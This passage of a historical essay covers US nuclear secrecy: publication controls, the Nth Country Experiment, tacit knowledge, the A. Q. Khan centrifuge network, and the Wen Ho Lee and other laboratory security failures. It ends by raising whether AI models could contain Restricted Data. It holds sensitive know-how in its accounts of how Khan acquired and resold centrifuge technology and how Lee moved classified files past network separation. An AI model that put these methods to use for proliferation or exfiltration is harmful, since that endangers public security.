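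Export rules were another possible means of control. They required a licence to send unpublished technical data on cryptographic devices abroad, which could affect researchers who discussed new work with foreign colleagues. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that applying the rules to ideas that scientists and mathematicians had developed themselves was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The administration did not publish this opinion, and lawyers for the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with it.

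Inman still wanted some control over publication. He testified in March 1980 that he was trying to work out "what kind of regulation, not necessarily what kind of legislation" could protect both intelligence work and basic research. He favoured a board with government and university experts. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, had set up a study group to discuss the problem with the NSA.

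Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, argued that restrictions would do more harm than good. He wrote that most of the countries still using weak codes were poor, and that even they were improving theirs. The United States depended more on computers than any other country, so it had the most to lose if its banks and businesses could not protect their messages.

In early 1981, the study group recommended voluntary review, under which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could request changes but not compel them. The system depended on authors' cooperation, as Breit's committee had in 1940. The House committee had already warned that the academics in the group were taking it on faith that open research posed threats the NSA would not describe. As late as September 1980, nobody had given the academics the Justice Department's opinion.

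### The House report on Restricted Data

The House Committee on Government Operations found no evidence that cryptographic ideas were secret from birth, but it reached no formal judgment on Restricted Data. The files from the *Progressive* case did not arrive by its deadline, so it published the facts and promised a later report with recommendations.

The committee's hearings nevertheless showed that the Energy Department had little control over private authors. Department witnesses acknowledged that no law prohibited merely possessing Restricted Data. The committee also concluded that the government could not require private researchers to submit their work for review. The department's present regulations, which postdate the hearings, do require such review before publication.

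The department argued that the Act had worked because two judges had issued orders under it. Representative Paul McCloskey disagreed, because the information had come out anyway. He asked Eric Fygi, a department lawyer, whether the threat of using the law was more useful to the government than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true", though he denied that it was a deliberate policy.

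McCloskey thought this threat fell hardest on government scientists, whom prosecutors could charge without proving any intent to harm the country. In a separate statement in the report, he counted nine people, six of them government employees, who had written about weapons using information they believed was already public, and whose writing the department then classified. He introduced a bill that would have excluded lawfully published information from Restricted Data and allowed private citizens to be punished only if they specifically intended to harm the United States or help another country. Neither change is in the present Act.

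## How long nuclear weapons secrets lasted, 1945 to today

How long a nuclear secret lasted depended on whom the government was keeping it from, and on whether it was an idea, a production method or a detailed record. Before Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb appeared in 1979, the US government spent six months trying to keep the principle it described from magazine readers. By then, five countries had tested a hydrogen bomb, and weapon designers in the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had known the principle for at least eleven years.

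### First tests by country

The table counts calendar years from the first American test of each type, in July 1945 for fission bombs and November 1952 for thermonuclear (hydrogen) bombs.

| Country | First fission test | Years after US | First thermonuclear test | Years after US | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – | Own work, with British and refugee scientists |
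| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953, with a more advanced type in 1955 | 1 (3) | Espionage and own work for fission, mostly own work for thermonuclear |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 | Wartime partnership, then own work |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 | Mostly own work |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 | Soviet help until about 1960, then own work |
| India | 1974 | 29 | 1998 (disputed) | 46 | Civilian nuclear programme |
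| Pakistan | 1998 | 53 | None | – | Centrifuge designs from Europe, purchases, Chinese help |
| North Korea | 2006 | 61 | 2017 (claimed) | 65 | Own reactor programme, with suspected purchases from Pakistan |

Israel is missing because it has never openly tested a weapon. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi mentioned rumours that Israel had more than 100 bombs.

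Each interval ends when a country exploded a device, which could be long after it learned what it needed to know. For example, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it. The Soviets then spent much of the next four years obtaining uranium and building reactors and factories.

Politics also affected when countries tested nuclear weapons. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s. It did not test one until May 1998, about two weeks after India held a new series of tests. Scott Kemp, who studies nuclear security at MIT, said in *3 Questions* (MIT News) that most countries able to build nuclear weapons had not done so. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges for enriching uranium but built no bombs.

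Britain took seven years to test its own bomb, even though its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off their American sources, as Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. The British also had to build their own reactors and plants, so the Act alone does not explain the seven years.

The Soviet interval is the most informative of the seven because Stalin made the bomb his highest priority within weeks of Hiroshima, so lack of will explains little of the delay. Espionage probably saved the Soviets one to three years, so a determined rival with good physicists and no spies might have needed roughly five to seven years. That estimate includes the time to mine uranium and build factories, which secrecy about design did not affect.

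### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry that an indefinite number of countries might follow, which they called the "Nth country problem". In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how much protection the secrecy of bomb design still gave. The Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) explains that the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified information alone.

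The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reconstructed the experiment from heavily censored reports. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started work that spring. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. The managers had expected the experiment to last one year, but it lasted three. The participants worked on it part-time, for a total of about three person-years.

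The three participants could use published literature, unclassified reports in the laboratory's library, and the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's facial expression might have told them they were on the right track. All three still needed Q clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data.

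Dobson and Selden finished a draft report in December 1966 and submitted their design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They spent months briefing officials at the weapons laboratories, the CIA and the State Department without knowing whether the design would have worked. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, the weapons designer who had edited their report, told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The State Department called the design workable in an announcement.

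The three years may overstate how hard the task was. The participants admitted they could have finished a simpler design much sooner but had preferred the more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory observed that a government might care more about quick results.

However, Frank put the physicists in the top quartile of Americans with doctorates in the subject, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also knew that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of publications on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics that the wartime scientists had lacked. Their result is evidence about what an outsider could work out in 1967, when the task was much easier than it would have been in 1945.

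Nobody built the device, and the participants did not have to produce any fissile material. An appendix to their report estimated that plants to produce it would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run. The participants also saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing.

The Department of Energy still withholds most of the report, including the list of unclassified publications that the physicists read. Because the physicists succeeded, their list would save a new designer much of the searching. The department gives the same reason for classifying some collections of public facts.

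### The argument from unwritten skill

Frank did not think the experiment had shown that bombs were easy to make. He told his audiences that many people after the war had believed in a secret that could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper, but that most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) developed this idea into a theory. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Someone who can ride a bicycle usually cannot explain how. If building a bomb depends on such skill, a stolen design is not enough, and the thief's engineers have to relearn much of the work by trial and error. By the same argument, if the existing designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important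 sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to invent them again.

Their evidence includes the fact that the Manhattan Project's physicists did not foresee the difficulty. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them engineers. The Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it, and Britain took longer still and ended up with a different design. Iraq bought key equipment before the 1991 Gulf War but needed time to learn how to operate it.

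They also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines did not replace human judgement. The United States then had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis adds that training one takes about ten years.

Livermore's early history gives some support to this view. The government founded the laboratory in 1952 and gave its staff access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. But Dennis also says the staff had insisted on unfamiliar designs and materials, which would have made failure more likely for anyone.

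The Soviet comparison is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. If the plutonium was not ready until 1949, the four years are little evidence of how long the designers needed to acquire their skills. They also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did.

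Dennis replies that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it. The programme fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, which gives other governments time to respond. He also points out that skills can be built into standard equipment. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley. Industrial companies can now buy accelerators ready-made.

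In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined centrifuge development in about twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could now make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled imports. In his account, the technical barrier disappeared gradually during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools became capable of what had once been advanced engineering. The remaining difficulty is managing a research programme, at which Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed.

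Tacit knowledge therefore probably protected the first nuclear powers for some years after they lost control of their documents. This protection weakened as tools improved and was always weakest against countries with experienced engineers.

### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuges

The most damaging theft after the 1940s was of a method for making weapons material. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering company. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, German and Dutch consortium that enriched uranium in gas centrifuges. Within a week Khan's employers let him into Urenco's plant at Almelo, although he had no clearance for it, and he went back many times.

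India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, made Khan's knowledge more valuable. That September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. Dutch intelligence had begun watching him soon after he joined FDO, because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his job. In October 1975 his employers moved him away from enrichment work, and on 15 December he suddenly left for Pakistan.

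Khan took copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials, according to Laufer. The Dutch government has been more cautious. After inspectors found centrifuges of an old Urenco design in Iran and Libya, its foreign minister wrote in a letter that the discovery strengthened a "serious suspicion" that Khan had stolen the blueprints. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, quotes the letter. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had never received a proper summons.

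The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the drawings. Pakistan had begun buying parts from Urenco's suppliers before Khan left, and it could keep buying what it could not yet make. Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan's return.

Documents on bomb design seem to have mattered much less. According to press reports cited by Dennis, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's work, since its engineers still had to learn how to build the device. By then the enrichment plant was already running, giving Pakistan a supply of material that blueprints could not have provided.

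Khan later reversed the network he had used for buying and sold through it, as RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* recounts. He reportedly ordered twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence services apparently missed the change because they believed he was working only for his own country. The customers included:

- Iran, which reportedly received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995;
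- Libya, which from 1997 received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, then ordered parts for 10,000 of a better model;
- North Korea, which probably received some centrifuge equipment and drawings, though its government denies dealing with the network, according to Breivik and Toft, in *The A.Q. Khan network*.

Iraq apparently turned down an offer in 1990 because officials suspected a trap. Khan's sales to Libya alone reportedly brought him over $100 million.

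Libya also bought weapon blueprints, apparently of Chinese origin, in late 2001 or early 2002. In October 2003, authorities seized a ship, the *BBC China*, carrying parts for another 1,000 centrifuges. When Libya renounced nuclear weapons that December, it had a bomb design and many of the parts for an enrichment plant, but its programme was still at an early stage. Libya had fewer engineers than Pakistan and gained much less from the records that had helped Pakistan within three years.

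Kemp's work raises the possibility that Pakistan could have developed centrifuges without Khan's documents, as other countries did. In that case the theft saved years, and perhaps many failed prototypes, but was not the only possible route. Urenco's secrets also spread through publication. From 1987 Khan's laboratory published papers on centrifuge design that included information American and European governments would normally classify, so the countries that had developed the technology could no longer decide what became public.

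### Planned release and the reversal of the 1990s

The government declassified many secrets itself. The Smyth Report made the basic science public in August 1945. After the 1954 Act relaxed the test for declassification, American scientists presented formerly secret reactor research at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. In 1958 the United States and Britain declassified their work on controlled fusion. Each time, officials released civilian science that companies and universities could use but kept weapon design secret.

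Hazel O'Leary, who became Energy Secretary in 1993, extended this policy to the history of the arsenal. Her Openness Initiative disclosed more than 200 nuclear tests that the government had never announced. She also worked with Russia to release information about the whole series of Soviet tests. The Defense Department resisted strenuously, according to the History News Network.

In 1995 President Clinton ordered the automatic declassification of most records more than 25 years old. Restricted Data was exempt, but old military and diplomatic files might contain some that nobody had noticed. An agency that released millions of pages in bulk could easily release a weapons secret among them.

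Senator Jon Kyl's amendment addressed this risk. In the *Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999*, the U.S. Congress ordered officials to write a plan for preventing accidental releases. Until 60 days after they submitted the plan, agencies had to check every page of a record covered by Clinton's order for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data before declassifying it. After that, agencies could skip the check only for records they had found "highly unlikely" to contain either.

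The members of Congress who negotiated the final text of *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1998) wrote that they did not intend it to slow declassification. The Federation of American Scientists, in a note on the text, expected it to stop automatic declassification for at least several months.

A year later Senator Trent Lott's amendment extended the review to records that agencies had already found suitable for release. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that his office presented it as a way to learn how much weapons information had got out. By then a controversy over Chinese nuclear espionage had changed attitudes in Washington, and Bill Richardson, Energy Secretary since 1998, had halted his department's own programme for declassifying documents.

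The reviewers found that some restricted material had been made public by mistake. By February 2000 the Department of Energy (2000) had audited about 52 million pages from other agencies. In one later batch of about two million publicly available pages, the department found 94 pages of restricted material, or roughly one in 21,000. In another batch of 1.28 million pages, it found 574, or about one in 2,200. The rates may differ only because the reviewers chose different files.

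These rates do not show whether the reviews were worth the delay. A single page on weapon design could matter more than thousands on old storage sites, and the counts do not distinguish between the two. The reviewers also could not know whether anyone had already copied the pages. If someone had, removing them from the shelves achieved little. The Kyl rules were still in the U.S. Code in July 2026 and required a report to Congress on accidental releases every two years.

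### Months, years and decades

Discoveries stayed secret for the shortest time when rival laboratories were close to making them. In 1939 the Paris and Columbia groups found fission neutrons within weeks of each other, so Columbia's decision to hold back its papers achieved almost nothing once Paris published.

The working principles of the weapons stayed secret from a capable state for years. The hydrogen bomb is a better test than the fission bomb, because the information Fuchs gave the Soviets about it was wrong. Soviet scientists still tested a thermonuclear device within a year of the Americans and a more advanced one within three. Some of that speed may have come from knowing that the Americans had succeeded. The hydrogen bomb's working principle stayed out of American magazines for 27 years, but few people outside governments were trying to work it out, and those who tried had no laboratory.

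Production methods could stay secret for one or two decades if nobody stole them. By Kemp's dates, the centrifuge was advanced technology in the 1960s, and most states could make one by the end of the 1980s. Khan's theft shortened that to a few years for Pakistan. With or without theft, a country still needed time and money to build a working plant, and this often delayed it more than the secrecy did.

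Detailed records and facts about the arsenal stayed secret longest. Physicists can't calculate where the Army stored its bombs in 1955 or reconstruct the exact drawings of a particular warhead, so outsiders have to steal such information or wait for its release. Some of the tests O'Leary disclosed had been secret for about three decades, and most of the Nth Country report remains secret after nearly six decades. But foreign intelligence services may have had a document for years while it remained classified, as American officials came to suspect in the 1990s about the W-88 warhead.

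## Security failures at the weapons laboratories since the 1970s

Since the 1970s, the American weapons laboratories have dealt with suspected spies, employees who broke the rules, and disks that nobody could find. Investigators often could not tell theft from carelessness, even after years of work. The suspected loss of information about the W-88 warhead to China led to the largest reforms, although no one has been convicted of giving China that information.

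### The W-88 dispute

In 1995 a volunteer gave the CIA a secret Chinese document containing design information on the W-88, the small, advanced warhead on Trident II submarine missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, Chinese intelligence had directed the volunteer, for reasons American officials did not know. Officials already suspected that neutron bomb information had been lost from Livermore in the late 1970s or early 1980s. The laboratory had dismissed a scientist over the suspected loss, but prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge him.

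A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox published the most alarming account in May 1999. It said China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on a ballistic missile. The committee judged that the thefts gave China design information "on a par with our own" and had helped it move from 1950s designs to modern ones within a few years.

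The intelligence agencies had finished a more cautious assessment a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained secrets through espionage, and that these had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons by helping its designers avoid less promising approaches. But they did not know whether China had blueprints. China had also learned from published sources and its own research, and an official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that experts could not determine how much of its knowledge came from spying. The agencies thought China was more likely to have used American designs to inform its own programme than to have copied them.

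The two reports also differed on how many designs China had. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* pointed out that the agencies were sure of losing design information on only two warheads, the W-88 and an older neutron warhead. China had some classified information about four others, but not their designs.

Wolfgang Panofsky, one of four Stanford scholars who reviewed the Cox report that December, called its allegations of theft "largely unsupported". He argued that if China deployed new warheads, nobody could say how much stolen secrets, published knowledge or Chinese research had contributed to them. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, replied that almost all the report's important findings rested on classified information. If so, the public could not check those findings. Norman Dicks, a member of the committee, admitted that the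 report was a "worst case assessment", according to the Carnegie Endowment (1999).

Chinese weapons scientists gave a different account to Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had visited them in the 1990s. They said they had begun work on small warheads in the 1970s but, lacking supercomputers, had not succeeded until a test in September 1992. They had an obvious interest in claiming the credit. The agencies' account fits the history of the Soviet bomb, in which espionage sped up the work of capable physicists.

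Investigators also focused too narrowly on Los Alamos in their search for the source. Robert Vrooman, the laboratory's former head of counterintelligence, said a detailed description of the W-88 had gone to 548 recipients across the government, the military and private companies. By November 1999 the FBI had reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to one of the organizations that assembled the weapon, possibly Sandia, Lockheed Martin or the Navy. Dividing up the work inside Los Alamos could not protect a description that so many people elsewhere had received.

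### Peter Lee

Peter Lee, a physicist, admitted disclosing secrets in person. On a trip to China in January 1985, he told nuclear scientists about classified work he had done at Los Alamos using lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. In May 1997, while working for the defence company TRW, he lectured at a Chinese weapons institute about using radar to track submarines, and did not report the lecture. His lawyer said he had wanted to help Chinese scientists and improve his reputation in China.

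Lee accepted a plea bargain in December 1997 and received a year in a halfway house. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because the Energy Department had declassified the laser information in 1993, eight years after he revealed it. The Navy also did not want the radar work discussed in open court.

### How Wen Ho Lee copied the design codes

Wen Ho Lee, who had no connection to the Peter Lee case, wrote simulation codes in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. In 1996 Energy Department investigators named him as the most likely source of the W-88 leak. The FBI never established that he was the source, but in March 1999 it discovered that he had copied a large collection of weapons files.

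The fullest account of the copying comes from the prosecution. Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Statement for the Record*, the Attorney General and the director of the FBI, explained that the laboratory's computer system had a secure part, for people with Q clearances, and an open part that could be reached over the internet. Scientists sometimes had a legitimate reason to move unclassified work from the secure part to the open one, and the laboratory provided a computer for the purpose. Lee got around these barriers in several steps:

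- In 1993 and 1994 he saved classified files with a command that labelled them unclassified.
- He used the transfer computer to move them to the open part of the system.
- Because he had no tape drive, he borrowed a computer outside X Division and copied the files onto portable tapes.
- In 1997, when the laboratory allowed tape drives on secure computers, he copied newer files directly to another tape.

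The files included programs that simulate a thermonuclear explosion, descriptions of particular weapons, and nuclear test results, according to a statement at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing. Reno and Freeh put the volume at the equivalent of 400,000 pages and said the downloading had taken nearly 40 hours spread over 70 days. Route Fifty's *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case* (2000) cites court documents that put it at 806 megabytes or more. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could now transfer 806 megabytes in about seven seconds.

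Some of the files stayed on the open system for up to six years. The laboratory's computers had logged every transfer under Lee's user number, but apparently nobody looked at the logs. Lee had signed a waiver in 1995 that let the laboratory audit his computer use, but a counterintelligence official had failed to find it, and the FBI believed it needed a warrant to search his office computer. In August 1997 Freeh told the Energy Department that the investigation no longer justified leaving Lee's access in place, but Lee kept it for another 16 months.

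Officials barred Lee from X Division in December 1998, but nobody told the laboratory's computer help desk, which restored his account when he asked. In January he began deleting files. When they did not disappear, he called the help desk again, and staff there explained how to remove the backup copies. Agents discovered the collection only after they searched his office and found a printed list of the files, which a colleague recognized.

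This case is the closest in nuclear history to the theft of model weights, because someone with authorized access copied much of a complete technical record without the owner noticing. Insiders at AI companies have since copied confidential files too.

### The prosecution and the missing tapes

In December 1999 the Justice Department charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but did not accuse him of passing it to anyone. The most serious charges, under the Atomic Energy Act, carried a possible life sentence and required proof that he intended to harm the United States or help another country. A judge denied him bail, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement.

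The government struggled to prove that intent. When the court told prosecutors to say which country Lee had meant to help, they named eight places, including China, Taiwan, Switzerland and Australia. In 1993, when he feared losing his job, Lee had allegedly considered looking for work in all of them except China. That suggested he wanted to improve his job prospects rather than spy. Lee said he had made backups because he had lost files in an earlier change of computer system.

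Experts also disagreed about how much harm the files could do. Stephen Younger of Los Alamos testified that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance". John Richter, another weapons expert, said that 99 percent of the information was public and that the most valuable information was the data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests. Reno and Freeh objected that the defence's experts had never examined the tapes. The Senate statement also lists test results among the files, which weakens Richter's distinction between the files and the test data.

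When Lee copied the files, the laboratory had labelled them "Protect As Restricted Data", a handling category for large amounts of changing computer data. Officials marked them Secret or Confidential only after the laboratory had fired him. The label should not have mattered much legally, since Restricted Data does not need to be marked to be protected by law. But a jury might have wondered why the laboratory had not marked its most valuable secrets more clearly.

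In August 2000 Judge James Parker ruled that prosecutors would have to explain the secrets publicly to a jury, so, as in Theodore Hall's case, the government might have to reveal secrets to win a conviction. An FBI agent also admitted that he had given false testimony about Lee at the first bail hearing, and called it an honest mistake.

On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and apologized for the "unfair manner" in which the executive branch had held him. Parker said senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation", as ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reports. Reno did not apologize, and told senators that Lee was "a felon".

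Seven of Lee's tapes were missing. About an hour before his plea agreement was due in court on 11 September, his lawyers disclosed that he had made up to seven more copies, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet's *Unsealed documents shed light on Wen Ho Lee plea deal talks* (2001). Lee said he had thrown the tapes away. FBI agents searched a landfill and reportedly did not find them. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone else read the files, or explained for certain why Lee wanted so many copies.

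Investigators also disagreed about why they had focused on Lee. Vrooman said Lee's Chinese ethnicity was a major factor and that investigators had ignored white scientists with similar backgrounds. In a Justice Department review, the prosecutor Randy Bellows rejected the charge of racism, but concluded that Lee and his wife should never have been the only suspects and that the FBI had spent years "investigating the wrong crime". In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him.

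### The 1999 report and a new agency

President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the laboratories. A panel under former Senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses. Its report, PFIAB (1999), found that the Energy Department had produced some of America's best science but that its security was terrible. On the W-88, the panel supported the intelligence agencies' assessment and rejected claims that China had learned very little or that it had nearly duplicated the warhead.

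The panel criticized the department's management most harshly, calling it a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" incapable of reforming itself. Clinton had ordered stronger counterintelligence at the laboratories in February 1998, but the department took more than a year to send them a plan for carrying out the order. The panel also found that the laboratories' computer networks were still "riddled with vulnerabilities", according to Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999).

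Rudman's panel recommended moving the weapons programme into either an independent agency or a semi-autonomous one inside the Department of Energy. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson opposed this at first because he thought it would weaken his authority. Congress created a semi-autonomous agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began work on 1 March 2000.

The new agency was less separate than Congress had intended. When Clinton signed the law, he told Richardson to carry out the duties of the agency's head until further notice. Richardson then planned to have some officials hold posts in both the department and the NNSA, which a House panel concluded would violate the law. The Senate confirmed the agency's first permanent head, General John Gordon, on 14 June 2000, while Los Alamos was searching for two missing hard drives.

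### Missing drives and disks, 2000 to 2006

The drives belonged to a team that would disable a terrorist's nuclear device in an emergency. Each was about the size of a deck of cards and held sensitive weapons information. Staff noticed on 7 May 2000 that the drives were not in their vault, but senior managers were not told until 1 June, although the rules required a report within eight hours. On 16 June someone found them behind a photocopier in a room that investigators had searched repeatedly.

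Two former members of Congress, Baker and Hamilton (2000), estimated in their review, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, that the drives had been missing for at least six weeks and possibly five months. IT World Canada reports that the FBI found no evidence of espionage and could not determine who was responsible. Carelessness, followed by fear of admitting it, seems the most likely explanation. The team had shared its vault with another programme. Baker and Hamilton recommended bar codes, encryption and a record of who took each item.

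POGO's *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos* reports that the laboratory lost another hard drive after introducing bar codes and sign-out sheets. POGO is a campaign group, and its account relies on unnamed sources. In July 2004 two more classified disks seemed to be missing. AIP's *Abraham and Domenici on Los Alamos Investigation* (2004) describes how Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham halted work with removable classified media throughout his department. The laboratory's director stopped nearly all work at Los Alamos.

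Investigators eventually concluded that the two disks had never existed. Staff had created bar codes for them and entered the codes in the inventory. Some parts of the laboratory stayed closed for months. The laboratory put the cost at about $120 million and the NNSA at about $370 million. The estimates differ widely because lost research time is hard to price.

A real loss followed in 2006, when police called to a trailer in Los Alamos found classified documents and a portable memory drive belonging to Jessica Quintana, a former contract archivist. She had been scanning old records at the laboratory and said she had taken some home to catch up on work. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Investigators found no sign that she had given the files to anyone. The laboratory had been counting its official disks carefully, but this did not prevent her from plugging in her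 own drive.

### Y-12, foreign recruitment and hacked networks

In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge and reached the building that stores the country's highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on it and waited for the guards. Some security cameras had been broken for months, and the guards were used to false alarms. The activists took no uranium or information, but the break-in showed that an expensive security system could fail because it was poorly maintained.

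Foreign governments can also hire people who have left the laboratories. In 2022 Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos since 1987 and had later gone to China to do research. Only 15 had been permanent staff. The count is not evidence that any of them took secrets, and most scientists are free to change jobs and countries. But they take their skills with them, and no computer log would record that. In 2020 a court gave Turab Lookman, a former Los Alamos physicist, five years' probation for lying about his contact with a Chinese recruitment programme. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on classified information.

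Hackers have also reached the department's networks without help from an employee. In 2020 they got into its business systems through tampered software from SolarWinds, and American officials blamed Russian intelligence. In July 2025 hackers entered NNSA systems through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, and Microsoft linked the wider campaign to China. The department reported no loss of classified information in either case. Keeping weapons data on separate networks probably helped, although Lee had shown that an insider could move files between them.

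### Audits of the insider threat programme

The Energy Department set up a programme in 2014 to detect employees, contractors and visitors who might misuse their access. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that, more than eight years later, the department had not put seven required measures in place. Outside reviewers had given it nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but it did not formally track what it had done about them. NASA, one of those reviewers, ended its work early because the department was not providing information, according to NY1's *Watchdog urges Energy Dept to improve nuclear security protections* (2023).

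The programme's senior official worked in the security office, while the staff who analysed incidents worked in counterintelligence and reported separately to the Secretary. The budget included no dedicated money for the contractors that run the weapons sites. Fox News, citing the GAO report, reported about 250 insider incidents in 2017. Most were unintentional, so a programme designed only to catch spies would miss them.

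In December 2024 the department issued a new order that put incident analysis under the senior official and spelled out the contractors' duties. By May 2026 GAO considered five of its seven recommendations complete and the other two, on tracking reviewers' findings and working out what resources the programme needs, partly complete. The department has written better rules, but these updates do not yet show that it catches more insiders.

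### Why the reforms were repeated

According to the 1999 board, government bodies and independent panels produced about 115 reports on the department's security between 1979 and 1999. Many identified the same faults. A year later, Rudman was not surprised by the missing hard drives, and said the department had done little to follow his board's advice.

Confusion about who was responsible for security explains much of why the failures kept recurring. Baker and Hamilton asked who was in charge of security for the emergency team and got different answers from the laboratory, the department and the team itself. The University of California ran Los Alamos under a contract that made the university responsible for security, but the former head of a university committee on the laboratories did not know this. After the W-88 scandal, Richardson had appointed a "security czar" who controlled policy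 and budgets. Baker and Hamilton thought this made matters worse, because the czar had no direct authority over the people doing the work.

Reformers also tended to fix the most recent failure. After drives went missing, Los Alamos counted its drives more carefully, but the archivist used a drive that was not on any inventory. Some of the more basic work lacked money. In 1999 the department raised its request for computer security from $2 million to $35 million, and Congress refused the increase because it wanted better management first.

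Fear of punishment may have discouraged people from reporting mistakes. Baker and Hamilton found that staff feared prosecution after the Wen Ho Lee case and had become less open with inspectors. They recommended ending the department's "zero tolerance" policy so that employees could report a lapse without undue fear. An employee who had misplaced a hard drive in May 2000 had good reason not to report it, and any delay would have given a thief more time.

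### Morale, recruitment and output

Tighter security also slowed legitimate work. In April 1999 Richardson stopped scientists from using the computers that held weapons secrets while officials improved the laboratories' safeguards. Congress restricted visits by scientists from countries on a sensitive list, although the known cases had involved American employees. The department first considered lie-detector tests for more than 5,000 people, then reduced the number to about 800. Baker and Hamilton heard that new rules kept some employees from running necessary programs, because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

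They concluded that the investigations, together with a recent wildfire, had "devastated morale and productivity" at Los Alamos (quoted by AIP). They based this mostly on interviews at the worst moment of the crisis and did not measure how much research the laboratory had lost. The 2004 shutdown, over two disks that turned out not to exist, is firmer evidence of the effect on output because it stopped most of the laboratory's work.

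The effect on recruitment is harder to measure. A departmental task force that visited several sites in 1999 found that distrust was common and that managers and colleagues had questioned the loyalty of Asian American employees. In 2000 some Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the laboratories. Los Alamos depended on attracting people who could easily work elsewhere, including many of Asian descent, so suspicion of a whole group could deprive it of the expertise that its secrecy was supposed to protect.

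## AI models that may themselves contain Restricted Data, 2023 to 2026

An AI model might produce nuclear weapons information that its developer never had and no official has seen, whereas spies and careless employees could only reveal what the government already had. The Atomic Energy Act covers such information whatever its source, so it may already apply to some models.

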